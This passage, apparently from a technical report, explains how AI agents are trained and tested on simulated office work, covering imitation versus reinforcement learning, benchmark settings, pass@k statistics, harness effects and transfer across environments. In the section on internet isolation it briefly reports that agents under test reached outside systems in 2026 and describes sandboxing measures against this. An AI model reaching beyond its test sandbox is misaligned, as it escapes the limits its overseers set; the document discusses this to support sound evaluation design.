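Supervised fine-tuning uses only the successful attempts and increases the probability of each token the model wrote in them. It doesn't train the model to predict the tool outputs, because the model only has to read those. In the Kenvue example, attempt A gets a positive weight and the other three get none. The model can learn from A even if a stronger model or a person produced it.

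This makes imitation most useful when the model almost never succeeds on its own. If imitating a stronger model raises its success rate from 2% to 10%, the share of wasted groups of 16 attempts falls from 72% to 19%, and reinforcement learning becomes practical. Imitation also suits work for which good examples are easy to get but a reliable grader is not. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that imitation was increasingly used to teach models to alternate between reasoning and tool calls.

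Its main weakness is that the model sees the situations a successful worker gets into, but not those that the model's own mistakes create. Developers can reduce this problem by including examples that contain errors. For scientific tasks, *Sage-A1.5* kept some trajectories in which a tool call failed and the agent recovered.

Pan and colleagues used both methods on a small Qwen model. They first trained it to imitate Claude Opus 4.5 on about 3,000 office tasks, then trained it with GRPO on about 1,000 others, using groups of four attempts per task. They tested the model on GDPval after each stage.

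| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 32.4 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks completed | 86.8% | 78.2% | 90.9% |
| Tool-call steps per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Tool errors per task | 2.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| Deliverables rechecked | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |

After learning by imitation, the model worked much longer and checked its files, but left more tasks unfinished. Reinforcement learning preserved most of these new habits and raised the completion rate above its original level. The share of steps with an error hardly changed, from 43% originally to 42% after imitation and 39% after reinforcement learning, so the model seems to have improved mainly by continuing after errors.

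The experiment shows that the second stage helped after the first. It does not show that reinforcement learning is better than imitation, because the two stages used different tasks and no model got an equivalent amount of further imitation. When Pan and colleagues repeated the second stage without rubric rewards, the model still improved from 45.3 to 49.5, so most of the gain did not depend on the detailed rubrics.

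A newer method, on-policy distillation, combines features of both. The model makes its own attempt, and a stronger teacher model identifies the continuations it rates as likely at each token. This gives the model detailed guidance in the situations its own actions create. The *Sage-A1.5* team used this method for work whose final results are slow or expensive to obtain, and Reflection used it to combine two separately trained versions of Beam. On-policy distillation needs a teacher that already does the work well, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a grader and an occasional success.

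Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. GRPO can reinforce only what the model has tried, and some studies find that it makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. Cursor's researchers found that both the average score and the best score across several attempts rose during Composer 2's training. This is evidence against a simple trade-off between reliability and range, but it doesn't establish that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. A solution that the untrained model would find once in a thousand attempts could look new in a test that allows far fewer.

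## Running the environment as a test

A test run proceeds like a training run until the grader returns a score. A test records that score but doesn't use it to update the model's weights, so every attempt measures the same model. The attempts also measure the same agent if the tasks, agent harness and limits stay the same.

### What stays fixed

Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* gives the settings for the current APEX-Agents leaderboard. Each model attempts the same 240 tasks three times in the same agent harness, at its highest reasoning effort (the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts). Mercor averages the three results; counting only the best would raise the scores.

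The leaderboard runs allow 100 turns and three hours per attempt, according to Mercor's instructions for running the benchmark through Harbor. The Hugging Face page for the same benchmark gives a default of 250 steps, so people who follow different instructions may run different tests. Leaving the reasoning options unset can also affect results, because Claude models then run without extended thinking. The leaderboard run of Claude Opus 5.5 used maximum effort and allowed up to 128,000 tokens per response.

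Limits affect some agents more than others. Vidgen and colleagues set the original limit at 250 steps because agents that went further were usually stuck in a loop. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, exceeded the limit in 29.8% of its attempts, while no closed model did so in more than 3.2%. The limit on tokens per response varied by model, from 16,000 for Grok 4 to 262,144 for Kimi. Grok's lower limit probably had little effect, since it wrote only about 2,500 tokens in an average attempt.

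An evaluator also needs a rule for attempts that fail because of a broken connection or a crashed container. Rerunning them is fair if the rule doesn't depend on the score. If the evaluator looks more closely for faults after low scores, agents get extra chances on the tasks they failed. A complete log lets outsiders check whether the reruns followed the rule. For ShellBench, the benchmark of everyday errands, Koc and colleagues could reproduce the published pass rates from archived records for 79 of 94 combinations of model and agent harness. Reproducing the other 15 requires a final list of accepted attempts, which the published data do not include.

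### The shared software

Several software packages now run both training and tests. Mercor's Archipelago, which ran the original APEX-Agents, has three parts, each in its own container. One holds the workplace and its applications, another runs the agent, and the third grades the result. A developer can therefore replace the agent without rebuilding the workplace.

Harbor standardises the task folder. According to Mercor, each folder in APEX-Agents 1.1 contains the instruction, settings for the agent, any files to add to the shared world, a reference solution and a grader. One command runs a single task, and a slight variation runs all 240. The format can also be used for training. Koc and colleagues' tasks are in Harbor format too, and the company that organised the building of those tasks uses the same process to make training tasks for AI laboratories.

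OpenEnv, the toolkit behind Calendar Gym, lets any training or testing program use the same commands to reset an environment and act in it. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym runs the model on one kind of server, the agent's loop of calls on another, and the tools and scoring on a third.

Prime Intellect's library, verifiers, originally treated an environment as one package, but *verifiers v1* splits it into a *taskset* and an agent harness, because many agents now come with their own tools and their own ways of summarising long conversations. In July 2026, Prime Intellect released 23 tasksets in this form for both testing and training. They contain about 198,000 software-engineering tasks, 137,600 search tasks and 28,600 command-line tasks, or about 365,000 in total. Few of the tasks are office work, and the company had to repair some of the original datasets before the release.

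Moving from testing to training can take very little work. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises that Zapier can turn AutomationBench, its 600-task benchmark, into a training run with one command. This is a vendor's claim, but it is plausible because training needs the same tasks, tools and scores as testing. Once a model has trained on a task, that task is no longer held out for that model.

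### One task in two runs

Mercor forbids training on APEX-Agents 1.1, so suppose a developer writes a task like the Kenvue one, with another company's valuation workbook and accounts, and uses it to train one model and test another. Both runs use the same folder. The settings below are typical of the training runs and benchmarks described so far.

| Stage | Training run | Test run |
|---|---|---|
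| Choosing the task | The software picks it because the model sometimes succeeds | The task is on a fixed list |
| Copies of the workplace | 16 | 3 |
| Model | Changes between attempts, sometimes during one | Stays the same |
| Attempt exceeds a limit | The software may drop it | Counts as a failure |
| Right ratio, but no file names | 0.75, with partial credit | 0 |
| Use of the scores | Compared with one another to change the weights | Averaged into the model's pass rate |
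| Once the model reliably succeeds | The developer drops the task | The task stays for the next model |

In the test, an attempt's score has the same effect however the other attempts went, unlike in GRPO training. If one of the three test attempts meets every criterion, the model's pass rate on this task is one third. In a test the size of APEX-Agents 1.1, each task's pass rate has a weight of 1/240 in the overall score.

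### What each use needs from a task

Training usually needs many tasks because a task stops being useful once the model reliably solves it. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks for training, over 200 times as many as in the current version of APEX-Agents. Smaller sets can also work. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) describe a training run on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks.

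A training run can tolerate some faulty tasks. An impossible task only wastes computing time, and one wrong rubric has little influence among thousands of tasks. In a test, an impossible task lowers every model's score each time the test runs.

Such faults matter more as agents improve. Suppose 10 of 240 tasks are impossible. Removing them would raise a weak agent's score only from 24% to 25%, but a strong agent's from 84.2% to 87.9%. The impossible tasks would account for about a quarter of the strong agent's failures, so researchers studying those failures would spend much of their time on the benchmark's mistakes.

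Builders of tests therefore check each task more thoroughly. Mercor's experts audited the APEX-Agents tasks three times before choosing the 240 for version 1.1. Koc and colleagues had four people besides the task's author review each of their 100 tasks, and dropped any task that reviewers rejected more than three times. Of the 26 other benchmarks they surveyed, only seven report that at least two people checked every task.

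Tasks that no current model solves are also useful in a test if an independent expert has shown that they are solvable, because they leave room to measure improvement in later models.

Mechanize argues for spending more on training tasks because a poor task wastes the computing spent on it. The same argument applies to tests. If 50 models each attempt a faulty test task three times, the fault wastes the computing spent on 150 attempts and distorts 50 published scores, along with any decisions based on them. The extra cost of better test tasks is modest because the set is small. Paying $10,000 instead of $2,000 per task would add $1.9 million for 240 tasks, compared with $400 million for 50,000.

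The main argument against expensive test tasks is that the same money could buy more cheap ones. A buyer with $480,000 could get 240 tasks at $2,000 or 960 at $500, and the larger set would halve the random error in a score. But suppose 10% of the cheap tasks were impossible, compared with 2% of the expensive ones. An agent that can do 84% of sound tasks would score about 76% on the cheap set and 82% on the expensive one, and adding more cheap tasks would not bring its score closer to 84%. The cheap set might still be adequate for ranking models, since impossible tasks lower all the scores, but the expensive set is better for measuring how much work an agent can do. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so a buyer should ask for evidence that a higher price means fewer faults, such as the results of an independent expert's attempts.

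### Solving a task once, on average or every time

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can show how reliable an agent is, which you can't tell from its average score. For example, two agents can both average 50% when one always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

If pᵢ is an agent's chance of success on task i, the three usual measures are:

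pass@1 = average of pᵢ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Erratic has a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt, so over four attempts it has a 6.25% chance (0.5⁴) of failing every time and the same chance of succeeding every time. Its pass@4 is therefore 93.75%, and its pass^4 is 6.25%.

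| | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 93.75% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 6.25% |

Erratic is the better choice if correct results are easy to recognise, as when a test script checks a program. It would also be easier to train, since it produces both successes and failures on every task. Steady is better for work that nobody will check, provided its user knows which half of the tasks it can do.

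An evaluator doesn't know pᵢ and has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. With three successes in eight attempts at the Kenvue task, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts. Five of these contain only failures, so pass@4 is 65/70, or 93%. Pass^4 is zero, because no choice of four can consist entirely of successes. Pass^2 is 3/28, or 11%.

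Real agents fall between these extremes. In January, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@1 of 24.0%, a pass@8 of 36.7% and a pass^8 of 13.4%. It solved 13% of the tasks all eight times, 23% some of the time and 63% never. An agent with a 24% chance on every task would have solved 89% of them at least once, so Gemini 3 Flash was much more like Steady. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 tied at 18.4% on pass@1, but Opus was more consistent, with a pass^8 of 8.8% against Gemini 3 Pro's 6.5%.

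On version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4 in September, at 56.3%. Bennett and colleagues describe tasks where a model found the relevant instructions in the project's messages in one run but did not look for them in another. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, although their standing instructions said useful information might be there. Such inconsistency may be easier to correct than a lack of financial knowledge.

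Pass^k also counts the grader's inconsistency against the agent. If its errors are independent, the original APEX-Agents judge passes a perfect answer to a four-criterion task about 92.6% of the time. A perfect agent would then have a pass^8 of only 54%. The real effect is probably smaller, because judges tend to make the same mistake about similar answers. Still, someone has to check the judge before a low pass^8 can prove that an agent is unreliable.

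### How precise a score is

A score depends partly on which tasks the builders happened to write. Vidgen and colleagues estimated the resulting uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, or resampling. They took an agent's 480 pass rates, one per task, and drew 480 at random, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so some tasks appeared several times and others not at all. They averaged the draw and repeated the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those averages is the confidence interval, which ran from 20.7% to 27.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

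With n tasks and m attempts at each, the variance of the score is approximately

(1/n) × [variance of pᵢ across tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/m].

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side. On 240 tasks, Steady's interval is ±6.3 points however many times it attempts each task, because its results never change and the only uncertainty is which tasks are in the set. Erratic's interval is also ±6.3 points with one attempt per task, but it narrows to ±3.7 with three, because all of its uncertainty comes from chance in each attempt. For an agent like Gemini 3 Flash, which solves most tasks either every time or never, adding new tasks narrows the interval more than repeating the same ones. Halving the interval takes about four times as many tasks.

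Two agents' scores can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. Claude Opus 4.5's interval in January was 15.5% to 21.3%, which slightly overlaps with Gemini 3 Flash's. But both agents did the same tasks, so a hard set would have lowered both scores. Vidgen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one agent passed and the other failed. A difference as large as the one between these two agents would arise by chance with a probability of 0.0005. The one-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 could easily have been chance (p = 0.56).

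These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because resampling individual tasks treats them as independent. The 240 tasks in version 1.1 come from 31 worlds, and an agent that misunderstands one project's files may fail several tasks in that world. If task results within a world had a correlation of 0.1, an interval of ±4.3 points would widen to about ±5.6. That correlation is an assumption, which an evaluator could avoid by resampling whole worlds. No form of resampling would capture a systematic mistake by the judge or the effect of a different agent harness.

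### APEX-Agents scores over 2026

The top score on APEX-Agents rose from 24.0% in January to 84.2% in late November, but Mercor revised the benchmark in between.

| Date | Leading model | pass@1 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | Original |
| Before the September revision | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.6% | Before 1.1 |
| September 8 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 1.1 |
| November 22 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.2% | 1.1 |

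The 49.6% comes from Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards*. Another company's implementation of this version, Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, gives the same model 47.1%. The 2.5-point gap could be due to chance or differences in the software.

Bennett and colleagues changed almost every part of the test for version 1.1. They halved the number of tasks and added information to the world files so that each task has one clear answer. They replaced the judge and told agents in the standing instructions that messages might contain relevant information. They also searched 26,302 trajectories for the software packages that agents' programs needed, and installed those that appeared at least 25 times. An agent that failed in January because a package was missing might now pass without being any more capable.

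Most of these changes would raise scores, and Bennett and colleagues report that clearer tasks did so overall. The new judge would lower them, because it no longer gives credit for hedged answers. The versions also measure partly different skills. The January agents made little use of mail and chat, where version 1.1 deliberately places some of the deciding information. The difference between 24.0 and 68.6 therefore doesn't measure how much the models improved. Running the January models on version 1.1 would help separate their improvement from the effect of changing the test.

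Scores within version 1.1 are easier to compare. The best score rose by 15.6 points in less than three months, far more than the uncertainty in either figure. Mercor puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2% (±4.3 points), Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% (±4.3) and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1% (±4.7), so the order of the top three is uncertain.

The latest figures are almost certainly pass@1 scores, although Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says that the leaderboard ranks models by mean score, the average share of criteria met. Mercor's newsletter labels the figures pass@1, and its figure for Fable 5.1, 68.6%, exactly matches the pass@1 that Bennett and colleagues reported in September. The difference between the two measures is large enough to matter. In January, Gemini 3 Flash had a mean score of 39.5% but a pass@1 of 24.0%.

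The overall score also hides differences between professions. The best results in November were 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law. The consulting tasks no longer separate the leading models well, while the legal tasks still leave some room for improvement.

### How much the agent harness changes a score

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies publish scores with very little information about the agent harness, prompts and tools behind them. Koc and colleagues' ShellBench results show how much the harness can matter. They ran 19 models in five harnesses, Hermes, OpenClaw, Pi, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. All but one of the model-harness pairs attempted 100 tasks three times at each of three effort settings, for a total of 84,600 attempts.

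For a typical model, the pass rate differed by 8.3 percentage points between the best and worst harnesses. In a typical harness, it differed by 47.9 points between the best and worst models. Across all the models, the choice of model therefore mattered much more than the choice of harness. Among the five highest-scoring models, however, the typical gap was 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 points between models.

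| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |

An evaluator who used only Claude Code would rank Fable 5.2 first by more than six points, but one who used only Codex would rank it fourth of these five models. No harness was best for every model, and the five harnesses' averages across 18 models differed by only 2.5 points. A harness's effect on the score depends mostly on which model it is paired with. A model doesn't necessarily do best in its own company's harness, since Fable did best in Hermes and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse in OpenAI's Codex than in Pi.

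Chance variation between attempts can't explain differences this large. GPT-6 Astra's three attempts gave mixed results 26.3% of the time. With that much variation and 900 attempts per harness, the best and worst of five identical harnesses would typically differ by a little over two points, but Astra's differ by almost ten. The comparison between models is less secure. Koc and colleagues chose the top five models by score, which guarantees that their scores are close, and another 100 tasks might produce a different top five.

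The ShellBench experiment covers everyday errands, so the size of the effect may differ in professional work. The instructions, tools and software all changed together between harnesses, so the experiment can't show which of them caused a difference. Mak and colleagues' experiment isolates one of these parts, the tool interface. Several of the ShellBench researchers maintain OpenClaw, but it came third of the five harnesses, so the results show no obvious bias in its favour.

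Reasoning effort can matter even more. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% at its lowest setting to 66.4% at its highest, the best result of any model at that setting. Averaged over all three settings, it came fourth. Mercor tests at maximum effort, which shows what models can do when cost is no concern, but a company paying for thousands of tasks might choose differently. Koc and colleagues estimate that GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.19 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra $1.10, though their average scores were only 1.1 points apart.

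Benchmark operators either run every model in the same harness or run each model in its developer's own. Mercor uses one harness for all models on APEX-Agents, which keeps conditions equal, but that harness may suit some models better than others. On an engineering benchmark that Mercor built with Google, Claude models run in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Gemini in Google's Antigravity. This is closer to what customers buy, but a difference in scores could come from the model or the harness. For RedlineBench, a test of contract negotiation, Mercor replaced the original mix of harnesses with Claude Code for every model. The ShellBench results suggest that using Claude Code could put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, although the tasks in the two benchmarks are very different. Running each leading model in two or three harnesses would show whether a ranking depends on the harness.

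### Isolation from the internet

Most of these tests keep agents off the internet for three reasons: live pages change, an agent might find the answers to a public benchmark, and an agent that can run programs and open connections can affect other people's computers outside the test. Agents under test did reach outside systems in 2026, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

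Many agents can run code, so even without a search tool, an agent can write a short program to download a web page or send a message unless the container blocks the connection. Blocking all outgoing traffic and then allowing only what the task requires isolates the agent more effectively. GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's genomics test, uses an offline workspace where the agent can run Python and R.

Complete isolation is difficult because the model usually runs on its provider's servers. An operator can keep the program that calls the model outside the workplace container and pass only tool calls and their results across the boundary. The access keys for the model and the judge can stay outside too, where the agent's programs cannot read them. The agent also must not be able to access the reference solution in the task folder.

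Some skills are hard to test this way. BrowseComp measures how well agents find obscure information on the web, and Mercor runs it with live browsing. For some jobs, a fixed collection of documents is a safer substitute for the live web. In τ³-Banking, a customer-support test, agents search an offline set of about 700 policy documents. Every agent sees the same material, but the test cannot measure how well an agent judges an unfamiliar website.

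## How far gains and scores carry beyond the environment

A laboratory that trains a model in a simulated computer shop usually wants the agent to work in other shops and other jobs too. It can check whether the gains carry over, which is called transfer, by testing the model in other environments before and after training. A company will find it harder to judge from a benchmark score how much of its own work the agent could do.

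### From Corecraft to other tests

Mehta and colleagues tested GLM 4.6 before and after its single pass through Corecraft's 1,000 training tasks. They used 150 held-out tasks from the same shop and three outside benchmarks. τ²-Bench Retail simulates customer service at another retailer. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, in 32 applications. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model calls functions correctly, one at a time ("simple") or several in one turn ("parallel").

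| Test | Gain in points | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, held-out tasks | 11.4 | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 7.4 | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 6.8 | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel | 4.5 | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple | 2.0 | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The gain on τ²-Bench Retail is the least surprising, because its tasks are so similar to the training tasks. Toolathlon gives better evidence of general skill, since few of its tasks involve customer support.

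Comparing attempts from before and after training suggests what carried over. In one Corecraft task, the agent has to find orders that a customer placed within 30 days after opening a support ticket. The untrained model found the orders but compared the dates inconsistently, while the trained one compared them explicitly and kept only the later orders. Checking dates this way is useful in other office work too, such as the Kenvue task, where it would help an agent choose the accounts dated December 23, 2025 over an earlier set.

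Training seems to have improved the model's reliability more than the range of tasks it can solve. With training, the number of Toolathlon tasks it solved in at least one of three runs rose from 32 to 38, while the number it solved in all three rose from 10 to 19.

If each version of the model attempted each of 150 tasks once, each Corecraft pass rate would be uncertain by seven or eight points, and the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 points. Both versions did the same tasks, which narrows that range, so the gain is very likely real, but its size is uncertain. Mehta and colleagues give the trained model's Toolathlon score as 25.6% ± 0.6, but that margin doesn't account for the choice of tasks, which adds about seven points of uncertainty to the score and somewhat less to the gain.

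The trained model's rank among other models on Corecraft didn't fully carry over to Toolathlon either. On the held-out Corecraft tasks, it beat Claude Opus 4.5 (33.5%) and passed five times as many tasks as Claude Haiku 4.5 (7.2%). On Toolathlon, it scored between Haiku and Grok-4.

Surge AI, which ran the experiment, sells environments, and its researchers credit the transfer to Corecraft's realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert rubrics. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because they trained one base model in one environment and left a comparison with simpler versions of the shop to future work. A much cheaper environment might have produced the same gains.

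### Transfer without a realistic workplace

There is some evidence that training in a cheaper environment could produce gains that carry beyond it. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) turned programming puzzles into about 13,000 small environments with no customers, files or company policies. In one, the agent must find the number in a sorted list that is closest to a given value. It can't see the list, so it uses a tool to look up one position at a time, then submits its answer.

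Reinforcement learning on these puzzles raised the score of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from 41.4% to 54.4% on the retail part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and from 26.8% to 31.2% on the airline part. Its score on a sample of 50 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld rose from 66.8% to 80.8%. The retail gain is larger than Corecraft's on τ²-Bench Retail, although the models and test versions differ. Realism therefore isn't necessary for transfer of this size. It might still help with skills that puzzles don't exercise, such as applying a returns policy or noticing that what a customer says contradicts the records.

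Du and colleagues also compared training methods and sets of tasks, using the same 32-billion-weight model for each comparison. The outside score in the table is the average across six benchmarks of tool use, household tasks and reasoning.

| Training | New CodeGym environments | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| Imitation of program-generated solutions | 65.6 | 41.3 |
| Imitation of a stronger model | 75.0 | 47.9 |
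| Reinforcement learning, all tasks | 75.0 | 46.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, selected tasks | 81.0 | 49.6 |

Training on the program-generated solutions more than doubled the model's score in CodeGym but did not improve its scores on the outside tests. These solutions contain the right tool calls but not the reasoning behind them, which may be why the model learned so little it could use elsewhere. Imitating a stronger model raised outside scores about three quarters as much as reinforcement learning on the selected tasks did, so reinforcement learning had only a modest advantage over good imitation here.

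Selecting tasks mattered more, raising the gain outside the environment from 3.9 to 7.3 points. Du and colleagues kept only tasks that needed 10 to 256 tool calls and offered at least four different tools, and that the untrained model failed in at least three of four attempts.

### When training in one environment hurts another

Transfer is usually much weaker when the environments have little in common. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small Qwen models, each in one of five environments, and tested each model in all five. The environments were WebShop, an online shop; SearchQA, question answering with a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game; BabyAI, a grid that the agent moves around in; and ALFWorld. The table gives average success rates in percent for the model with 7 billion weights.

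| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the environment where it took place and by 3.4 points in the others. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment and fell in the other five. The largest gain outside the training environment, 18.5 points, came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop. Both require the agent to write good search queries and pick out the relevant results. In WebShop, the untrained model often pasted the whole request into the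 search box.

The largest loss came from BabyAI training, which cut the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI gives the agent a list of permitted actions at every step. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on the list and then chose invalid actions in environments that don't provide one.

This explanation is plausible, but a smaller follow-up experiment casts doubt on it. Two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in BabyAI, one with the list and one without. Both improved there by about five points, and both still beat the untrained model when the list was missing at test time. Neither improved on ALFWorld, even when the prompt included a similar list. The follow-up doesn't settle the matter. The untrained model solved only one of 80 ALFWorld games, so a decline would have been almost impossible to detect, and the tests didn't include WebShop, where the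 big loss occurred. That loss may come from BabyAI's tasks, which reward going straight to the nearest suitable object, a poor strategy for shopping.

Training in several environments avoids much of the problem. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 82.5% on TextCraft, and its WebShop score stayed almost unchanged at 86.3%. Training on all five environments, one after another or mixed together, gave broadly similar results. But adding an environment does not always undo the harm from an earlier one. A model trained only on TextCraft scored 38.3% on WebShop, and further training on BabyAI lowered this to 23.0%.

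These are games and simple websites, and the models are tiny by current standards, so the 3.4-point average is a poor forecast for a large model in an office environment. Larger models may transfer more. In CodeGym, the average outside gain rose from 2.8 points for a model with 7 billion weights to 7.3 for one with 32 billion, although a 72-billion-weight model gained only 4.1 after half as many training steps. GLM 4.6 is far larger than any of these, and its outside tests involve calling documented software tools, as Corecraft does. Its size and that similarity probably both helped its gains carry over.

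### Learning office work from generated tasks

In the WorkGenesis and WorkFactory projects, skills transferred between more similar tasks. The training tasks and the tests have different authors, but nearly all of them require an agent to read files and produce a professional deliverable. Both projects trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, to imitate a stronger "teacher" model. Zhu and colleagues used 20,000 tasks with GLM-5.2 as the teacher, and Zeng and colleagues used 112,686 tasks with GLM-5.3.

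| Project | Test | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkGenesis | APEX-Agents, pass@1 | 13.4% | 25.2% | 29.7% |
| WorkGenesis | GDPval-AA v2, Elo rating | 1053 | 1352 | 1510 |
| WorkGenesis | JobBench, main tasks | 15.0 | 25.2 | 33.8 |
| WorkFactory | GDPval-AA v2.1, Elo rating | 879 | 1565 | 1646 |
| WorkFactory | JobBench | 28.9 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| WorkFactory | Workspace-Bench | 47.1 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
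| WorkFactory | OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 7.1 | 21.2 | 31.1 |

GDPval-AA is a version of GDPval in which a model judge compares the deliverables of two AI models. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, summarise the results. The gain from WorkGenesis was 299 points. On the usual scale, a lead of that size means winning about 85% of comparisons.

The gains are large on every test, and Zeng and colleagues found similar gains for models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights. But the two projects' results aren't comparable, because they used different agent harnesses and judges. The same untrained model scored 15.0 on JobBench in one project and 28.9 in the other. A change in the test set-up can evidently shift a score as much as a real improvement does.

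The choice of harness also limits the evidence for transfer. Zhu and colleagues recorded the teacher's work and tested the student in the same agent harness, Stirrup. Zeng and colleagues did both in Stirrup and Claude Code. Part of each gain may therefore come from learning to use a particular harness, and testing the trained models in a third one would show how much.

No student matched its teacher on any of these tests, and the choice of teacher mattered a lot. When Zeng and colleagues had two teachers do the same 30,000 tasks, the student of GLM-5.3 reached 1483 Elo and the student of DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 1248. This 235-point gap was slightly larger than the 219-point gap between the teachers.

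Better tasks had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison using 5,000 tasks per version, planning each piece of information and repairing faulty tasks raised the student's rating by 81 points. Adding more tasks also helped, but with diminishing returns. The first 5,000 added 447 points, while going from 75,000 to 110,000 added only 13. For a developer who already has tens of thousands of tasks, a stronger teacher would probably be a better investment than more tasks of the same kind.

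Pan and colleagues trained a model with imitation and then reinforcement learning on about 4,000 tasks. Besides GDPval, they tested it on OfficeQA, where it had to find numerical answers in office documents converted to plain text. Its score rose from 2.2% to 11.4% after imitation and to 14.8% after reinforcement learning, so it had learned something about reading documents as well as how to produce files that look finished.

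The GDPval results suggest that reinforcement learning produced more even gains across file formats than imitation did. Imitation added 14.8 points on tasks that ask for office files, which resemble the training tasks, but only 5.0 on tasks that ask for other formats, such as audio or video. Reinforcement learning then added 5.6 and 6.1 points, respectively. Its gains may have been more even because it strengthened general habits, such as fixing an error before writing the report. The share of errors that the model left unfixed before it wrote its deliverable fell from 55% before training to 16% after imitation and 11% after reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence of a difference between the methods, since it comes from one training run and a limited number of tasks in other formats.

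Together, the experiments suggest that a developer who wants broad gains should train a reasonably large model on many different environments, with tasks that are difficult for the model and use the skills it will need later. Xi and colleagues' results for BabyAI are a good reason to test for losses elsewhere as well, since an average gain can hide a serious loss in one kind of work.

### Three tests of professional work

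A model can improve on many benchmarks and still disappoint an employer if the benchmarks all simplify work in the same ways. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and DAYJOB are all meant to measure valuable work, but their tasks are very different.

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents. Professionals invented GDPval's tasks, based on their own work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Clients paid about $600 on average for work such as animating a pair of earbuds or arranging a song for particular instruments. The projects lean heavily towards multimedia because graders have to be able to judge the results by looking or listening.

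Surge AI built the third test, described in *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 130 tasks, a colleague sends a short request and leaves the agent to work out what is needed from a large folder.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | DAYJOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 in 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 50 in healthcare, 80 in finance |
| Request | Detailed, 337 words on average | Based on the client's brief | 49 words in healthcare, 81 in finance |
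| Files | About one per task | Only those needed | 20 in healthcare, 26 in finance, many irrelevant |
| Professional's time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 14 hours in healthcare, 17 in finance (estimates) |
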